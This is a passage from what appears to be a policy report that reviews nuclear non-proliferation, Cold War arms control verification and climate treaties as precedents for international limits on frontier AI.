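Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman go further in a 2015 paper, using a formal model to argue that the superpowers colluded to keep other states from getting the bomb. China's first test, in 1964, had surprised both superpowers. They shared an interest in preventing further proliferation, and each could restrain its own allies. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the NPT is a precedent for two leading rivals restricting everyone else, but a much weaker one for rivals restricting themselves.

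CSIS finds the collusion model convincing for the Cold War but doubts that it explains later events. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined the NPT in the 1990s, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Both are evidence against collusion being the full explanation, though the United States was by then powerful enough to press for the treaty without a Soviet partner.

Sanctions and military threats also made it riskier to pursue a bomb. UN sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea had mixed results, but those states had gone ahead despite the risk. A government that abandons the idea because it fears sanctions is never sanctioned, so looking only at sanctioned states makes sanctions seem less effective than they are. Israel used force instead, bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

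Most states may not have wanted the bomb very much. Robichaud suggests that a global norm against acquiring it may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. Regional treaties reinforced this norm. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. By joining, they assured their neighbours that they were not seeking any. Kaplow (2015) argues that agreements can be useful in this way even if they attract only states that already agree with them. When a state joins several such agreements, its decisions together help others judge what it wants.

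These explanations are more compatible with the treaty having had an effect than they seem. Inspections help governments identify which states to sanction. Companies that run nuclear power plants have a reason to oppose a weapons programme that would cut off their foreign fuel. The NPT probably restrained some states, mainly by making other kinds of pressure easier to apply. But the evidence does not justify crediting it with the whole gap between nine nuclear states and Kennedy's 25.

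### Where detection or response failed

The treaty's failures are easier to study than its successes, because they left evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* suggests judging an agreement by whether it can detect a serious violation, how soon, and what response follows.

The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared facilities throughout the 1980s but missed a large secret programme, which investigators found only after the 1991 Gulf War. According to CSIS, Iraq had a complete weapon design, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from its first test. The programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

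The IAEA's Board responded by confirming that inspectors must check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, which grew out of the same reform, did not help in states that refused it, such as Syria, where the agency largely missed the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Iraq later showed that accurate inspection may not be enough either. In early 2003, UN inspectors under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, reported no evidence of active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

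South Africa built six bombs while it was outside the NPT. It dismantled them around 1989, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. The IAEA then examined its records and facilities to check that nothing remained. By the time it dismantled the weapons, the government had less to fear from abroad because it had pulled its troops out of Angola's civil war and Soviet influence in the region was fading. Apartheid was also nearing its end, and the government did not want to leave the weapons to its successors.

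South Africa gave up the bomb before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports the sceptics. But the treaty still gave the new government a recognised way to prove that the country had disarmed, which it would have struggled to do alone.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections had given other governments years of warning, but those governments found no effective response that they were willing to use. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire, and China did not want North Korea to collapse.

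Supporters of the NPT point out that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That is true of North Korea only in a narrow sense, because it ran its reactor and separated plutonium while still a member.

**The A. Q. Khan network.** Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in several countries. Export controls were designed on the assumption that the sellers would be a small group of advanced industrial states. Khan bought parts from ordinary workshops, often in places with weak controls, and sold customers whole packages.

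Intelligence services discovered much of the network, but they broke it up only after it had been operating for well over a decade. In 2003, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Two months later, Libya renounced its programme and let the IAEA verify that it was gone. Pakistan's government pardoned Khan. Robichaud's judgement that the controls held up "surprisingly well" against the network is fair for Libya, which never got its centrifuge plant working, but too generous for Iran, whose first centrifuges were based on Khan's designs.

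### Iran

Iran belonged to the NPT from the start, but it hid its enrichment work until an opposition group exposed two sites in 2002. IAEA reports then described a much larger programme than other governments had known about. The agency and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran says its work was always peaceful.

Detection came late, but the response worked for some years. After UN sanctions and long negotiations, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in 2015. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and accept closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions. US officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to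 about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying with the limits.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

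On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90%, but reaching 60% takes most of the separation work needed to get there.

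The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating. They also left the IAEA unable to track Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on procedures for new inspections in September, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not agree.

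The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April. In June they signed a preliminary agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). They had until 17 August to settle the details but missed the deadline. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said the June agreement could still be a basis for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, an Iranian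 naval commander vowed to break an American blockade.

Since June 2025 the IAEA has inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, whose reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on material like the missing stock, but inspectors had not seen that stock for 17 months when the agency reported to its members in November 2026. In the report, described in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency also raises concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant for the first time on the day the 2025 strikes began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

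Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board's November meeting that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Military strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, since Iran needs working centrifuges to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%. But they also made the delay much harder to measure. Before the strikes, inspectors could account for nearly all of the most dangerous declared material. Now they cannot rule out that Iran has moved it to a plant they have never seen. Other governments may also notice that Iran was attacked while it was still in the treaty, whereas North Korea left and kept its weapons.

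### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members normally meet every five years to review how the treaty is working. In spring 2026, diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York and failed to agree on a final document (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). It was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

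This time the main obstacle was Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the eight-page draft forward for adoption.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states argued over one another's arsenals, nuclear testing and what should follow New START, the expired treaty that had limited American and Russian weapons. Yet they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. States without nuclear weapons had wanted a call for urgent negotiations but got only one for "constructive dialogue". The conference thus added to their long-standing grievance about the non-proliferation treaty's bargain.

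A third failure to agree on a final document is weak evidence about proliferation, although Viet called it "disastrous for this regime". A final document needs consensus, so a dispute between two states can block it, and all the treaty's obligations remain in force without one. No additional country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and delegates in 2026 still expressed general support for the treaty. The next conference is due in 2031. If Kaplow is right that recent violations make new ones more likely, an unresolved case in Iran could do more harm before then than the lack of a final document.

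## When have rival powers limited their own weapons?

The NPT does not cap the arsenals of the five nuclear powers it recognises, whereas limits on frontier AI would have to bind those leading its development. The limits that armed rivals have placed on their own weapons are a closer precedent.

Rival powers have rarely limited their own weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Even that total includes terms victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

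### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government was drafting a plan to give them up. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought inspectors could not adequately police atomic programmes that governments ran themselves, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Some people now propose a similar international monopoly for AI. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the authority existed.

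President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, but Baruch changed it first. The original relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and a provision to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. On 14 June 1946, he told delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

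The order of steps favoured Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet atomic resources, while the United States kept its bombs until later. The Americans could have learned what they wanted to know and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue.

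Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have disarmed, with little assurance about what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support.

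A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the project. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several problems would have been enough to make the plan fail, though they had much better sources on American thinking than on Soviet.

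### Three inspections or seven

The superpowers next tried to ban nuclear tests. Distant sensors could detect an explosion in the air, under water or in space. Underground tests were harder to identify, because seismologists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not findings from seismology. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors to ten, the chances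 would rise to 30% and 70%. Better instruments could therefore improve detection more than four extra visits would.

Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as espionage, and American analysts thought in 1963 that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would identify targets for a missile attack. In Washington, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but nobody knew how easily a state could use it without leaving other evidence.

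In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Each party checked the others using its own sensors and intelligence, known in arms control treaties as "national technical means". A 1996 treaty banned all nuclear tests and provided for about 300 sensor stations and a right to inspect suspicious sites, but it has never entered into force.

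### From satellites to factory gates

In 1964 the two superpowers discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The United States asked for inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, uses government records to show that American officials had privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants either.

Spy satellites made the next attempt to limit weapons easier. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in 1972, neither of which provided for inspectors.

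| Agreement | Signed | Main limits on each side | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT I | 1972 | No new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| SALT II | 1979, never ratified | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites and other intelligence |
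| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites and inspections |
| START I | 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, inspections and monitoring at missile factories |
| SORT | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads | No provisions of its own; START I's measures remained available |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, data exchange and simpler inspections |

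Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so the SALT negotiators limited launchers. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the negotiators also chose launchers because they mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, and a warhead in storage could not be used in one. But SALT I still allowed both sides to put more warheads on each missile.

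The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. A state that could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to attack first, so limiting defences made both sides safer. Governments had other motives too. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage in the same treaty.

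The INF Treaty covered missiles that crews could move at night without satellites seeing them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could demand in return. They called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a cereal factory to inspection, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

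The two sides eventually agreed to much narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could check the second stage inside a closed canister while revealing little else about the missile. Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspectors because they had concluded that their generals were hiding disorganisation more than military secrets.

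START I applied inspections to long-range missiles, which mattered more to both countries. The parties exchanged lists of their weapons and the weapons' locations, and inspectors visited declared bases at short notice to check the lists. The parties tracked each missile or bomber from when it was first counted under the treaty until its owner destroyed or converted it. The IAEA checks nuclear material in a similar way, but under START I the rivals inspected each other.

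### What happened when a party cheated

No outside authority could punish either superpower for breaking the treaties. The treaties instead set up joint commissions where the parties could raise suspicions in private, and either side could withdraw as a last resort.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not permit one. The Soviet Union denied a violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. But when the United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

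Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, and reports that verification caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That is encouraging, but undetected violations would not appear in the record. INF inspections ended in 2001, so the later dispute over compliance with that treaty is better evidence of how well American intelligence worked than of how well inspections did.

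Mayhew and colleagues blame the INF treaty's collapse partly on the parties' failure to make full use of their commission, and recommend settling disputes early and quietly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues by contrast that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled even though the Reagan administration had openly accused Moscow, which suggests that publicity need not prevent a settlement. By 1989, however, Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the United States, unlike Russia's leaders in 2019.

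### Why reassuring a rival can be dangerous

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from a deal that saves money and leaves the balance of power unchanged. If they fear cheating, they could in principle allow enough inspection to remove the doubt. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help in a war, such as where a base is vulnerable.

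Their model has a state B that might arm in secret and a state A that watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be what B gains from having the weapons rather than being caught and punished, and let *S* be the benefit B loses if the deal ends. Leaving aside the lower value of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

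S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

The bracket is the probability that A finds out, either because it detects the programme or because B succeeds and reveals its new weapons. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success, the right-hand side is 5, and A needs at least a 17% chance of detecting it. If B can arm faster and has a 20% chance of success, the right-hand side rises to 11, and A needs about a 44% chance of detection. States that can arm quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

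But closer monitoring may reveal so much that A would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has seen. Suppose B can safely accept inspections that give A at most a 30% chance of detection. A deal is then possible for the slower programme, at any chance of detection between 17% and 30%, but not for the faster one.

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes A can compensate B with better terms in their other disputes. A state expecting a permanent lead from AI might want more compensation than its rivals could credibly offer.

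Coe and Vaynman test the argument on the years between the world wars, the Cold War negotiations, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards where spies could see them. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making warplanes. Britain resisted inspections for fear of showing how low its military stocks had fallen. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors' visits to palaces and security offices, even though Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

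These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the cases were, but it does not mean that the danger of inspections caused 40% of all arming. The INF talks also show that the danger depends partly on who is judging it. Soviet leaders came to see it as mild within a few years, helped by a better device and a change of leadership. A theory that relies on such judgements can explain almost any result after the fact. Its best support comes from records made at the time, including British naval papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings, which show that officials did worry about what inspectors would learn.

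### Which technologies are easier to limit?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look for properties of a technology that would make the problem predictable. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, a deal needs more monitoring. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets unrelated to the deal. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found the following pattern.

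| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements are possible with limited access |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them | Drones and cyber weapons: agreements almost never emerge |

Long-range missiles fit both arguments well. A silo looks nothing like a civilian launch site, and few other industries use the same equipment. Missiles on vehicles were harder to monitor, but negotiators could still concentrate inspections on a few bases and factories.

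Biological weapons are much harder to limit. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons without providing for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret programme. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001. The United States had opposed them largely to protect its biodefence work, according to research that Coe and Vaynman cite. Daley notes that disputes over export controls and commercial secrets also contributed to the failure.

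Both arguments explain the missing inspections better than they explain why states signed the ban. A government that expected to cheat undetected gave up little by signing, so a treaty's existence is poor evidence of restraint. Chemical weapons fit these arguments less well. Chemical plants are common throughout the economy, yet members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention accept routine inspections and can request visits to undeclared sites. A technology with many civilian uses may therefore still be controllable. Data centres that run both commercial and military AI raise the same issue.

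### Parity, vulnerability and cost

Rivals seem more willing to agree when neither is far ahead. In 1946 the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and in 1964 the Soviet Union objected that a freeze would leave it with fewer weapons. By 1972 the two arsenals were more evenly matched, but satellites had also improved by then, so we can't tell how much parity contributed. Parity isn't strictly necessary, since the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States.

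Mutual vulnerability probably mattered more. Once each superpower could survive an attack and still destroy the other, extra missiles added little to its security, and it could give some up at little risk. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being strategically useful. Daley argues that a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason even to let rivals monitor its training runs. Uncertainty about whether a lead would last could make both sides more willing to accept limits.

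Experts disagree about whether a frightening crisis would make arms control easier. Baker credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with persuading leaders to do more to prevent nuclear war. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. Even after the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven.

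Cost gives rivals a reason to negotiate but does not explain when they succeed. The Cold War arms race had been expensive for decades before the INF Treaty. The United States spent at least $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in 1996 dollars, and independent estimates put Soviet military spending at 15–17% of national output in the late 1980s. Capping missiles saves a government the cost of building them, but capping AI would also mean giving up some commercial and scientific benefits.

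### The end of New START

In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in New START's data exchanges and inspections (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. For the first time in more than fifty years, the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

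New agreements with strong verification had already become rare. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

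Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the end of a period when rivals felt both vulnerable and able to trust each other, but their count cannot establish that. Some of the decline may reflect the success of the 1990s, since states did not need a second ban on chemical weapons. The categories are also loose. The analysis, which came out of a two-day research event, lists SALT as an example of independent inspection, even though the superpowers checked compliance with SALT by satellite.

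New START required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their weapons and forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from those satellites. Neither country is now bound by those rules, so although they can still photograph each other's silos, their estimates of each other's forces are likely to become less certain.

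## Why did climate treaties achieve less than the ozone treaty?

During the Cold War, arms control depended on how well each side could observe the other's weapons. Governments know fairly well how much greenhouse gas other countries emit, yet global emissions are much higher than when climate talks began. Governments were far more successful at reducing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

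### From binding targets to pledges

States began signing the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. It commits them to keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level and reporting their emissions. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and every state eventually joined, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialised states and the European Community binding targets for 2008–2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions. States with targets could trade emission permits, or earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries, which had no targets. This exemption helped keep the United States out. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States but set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton signed Kyoto in 1998, but President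 George W. Bush rejected it.

Kyoto did include a penalty. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell permits in the meantime. But states had yet to negotiate the next targets, so a state facing a penalty could hold out for an easy target, refuse any target or leave the treaty. Canada had promised to emit 6% less than in 1990 and was emitting roughly 17% more when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Its government said staying would mean buying about C$14 billion of credits. Japan and Russia remained members but took no targets for 2013–2020.

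Under the Paris Agreement, each state submits a new target every five years, and each target should be more ambitious than the last. Experts review each state's reports, and the parties assess their collective progress every five years. No rule obliges a state to meet its target, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 full participants in Kyoto's first period complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with credits and permits. Compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because industry in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had collapsed before the negotiations, leaving their emissions well below their targets. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what each country would have emitted without it.

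Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They measured the emissions inside each country and its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Governments that already planned to cut emissions may have been more likely to accept Kyoto targets. To correct for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would commit to Kyoto. They assumed that joining the court reflects a general willingness to join treaties and does not itself affect emissions.

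One study estimated that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by about 7% but did not reduce their carbon footprints, because imports made up the difference. If a country cuts its own emissions from 100 to 93 but imports additional goods whose production emits 7, total emissions stay the same. Economists call this shift leakage. The study's data end a year before the first target period began, so they show only how countries acted in anticipation of the targets.

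Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared each of the main emitters that had targets with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of places without targets whose emissions had followed a similar path before Kyoto. If Kyoto worked, the country's emissions should later have fallen below those of the mix, but Almer and Winkler found very little evidence that they did. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a more general version of the method and estimated that Kyoto had reduced emissions by about 7%.

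These results are hard to reconcile because nearly every rich country except the United States accepted a target, which leaves few good comparisons. Maamoun's result does not rule out leakage, since it covers only emissions inside each country's borders. Even if Kyoto caused a 7% reduction with no leakage, the global effect was small. If the countries with targets produced a quarter of global emissions, the reduction would be less than 2% of the total, or about one year's growth at the time. This is consistent with Røgeberg and colleagues' description of Kyoto as "a largely ineffective treaty", quoted in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*.

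### Before and after Paris

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares states' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. According to Desdemona Despair's summary of the 2026 report, *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and the mid-2010s and by 0.8% a year over the past decade. In that decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

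UNEP now considers overshooting 1.5°C unavoidable. Limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, the lowest overshoot still possible, would require emissions to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. States' new pledges, if met in full, would reduce emissions by only 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026).

Projections of warming have nevertheless fallen since 2015. The table combines figures from IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025), Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

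| Projection of warming by 2100 | Under current policies | If states meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, when states adopted the Paris Agreement | Just below 4°C | 3–3.5°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP calls the fall since 2015 significant but warns that its methods have changed. It is also unclear how much of the fall the Paris Agreement caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago, so the old projections may have been too high. The agreement may have encouraged investment in clean energy, but we can't observe what would have happened without it. Climate Action Tracker, a group that evaluates governments' policies, finds that overall progress has essentially stalled for five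 years.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined in February 2021. The Trump administration gave notice again in January 2025, and the United Nations' formal notification, *United States of America* (2025), set the exit for 27 January 2026. A month after that exit, the government also gave notice that it was leaving the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Both agreements let a state leave on one year's notice once three years have passed since the agreement took effect.

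Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledges adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming in 2100. That seems small for the second-largest emitter, but the estimate covers only the loss of the American targets, not the chance that other governments will do less as a result.

### Measurement was not the main obstacle

Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is fairly easy to estimate, because a tonne of a given fuel releases a predictable amount when it burns and governments already track fuel sales for tax and trade. Under Kyoto, industrialised states submitted yearly emissions accounts to expert reviewers. Canada's emissions were publicly known to be above its target years before it withdrew.

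The emissions accounts do have gaps. UNEP's estimate for 2025 has a margin of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, partly because methane leaks and forest clearance are harder to measure. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17% in some years. Armed forces do not have to report their emissions, which some estimates put at about 5.5% of the world total, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. The United States missed the deadline for its annual report in 2025. These gaps would matter if a state were close to its limit and faced a real penalty for exceeding it. But better measurement would not have made Canada stay in Kyoto or the United States join it.

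### Why a voluntary coalition stays small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines which environmental treaties can hold together when nobody can enforce them. It models states that first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut.

A simplified version again has 100 identical states and a cost of 10 for each cut, but each cut now benefits every state by 3 instead of 1. A state that cut alone would lose 7, so no state cuts alone. States that join the treaty do whatever is best for the members as a group. If all *k* members cut, each gets 3*k* − 10. This is positive only if *k* is at least 4, so a group of three would not cut.

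| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other three stop cutting |
| 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 12, because the other four carry on |
| 100 | 300 − 10 = 290 | 297, because the other 99 carry on |

Only a group of four is stable. A member of a group of four loses 2 by leaving, because the group's effort then collapses. In any larger group, a member gains 7 by leaving. Outsiders have no reason to join the four, since each already gets 12 without contributing and would get 5 as a member. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to disease, describes these incentives as a carrot and stick. Members reward a newcomer by doing more and punish a departure by doing less, which also hurts the remaining members.

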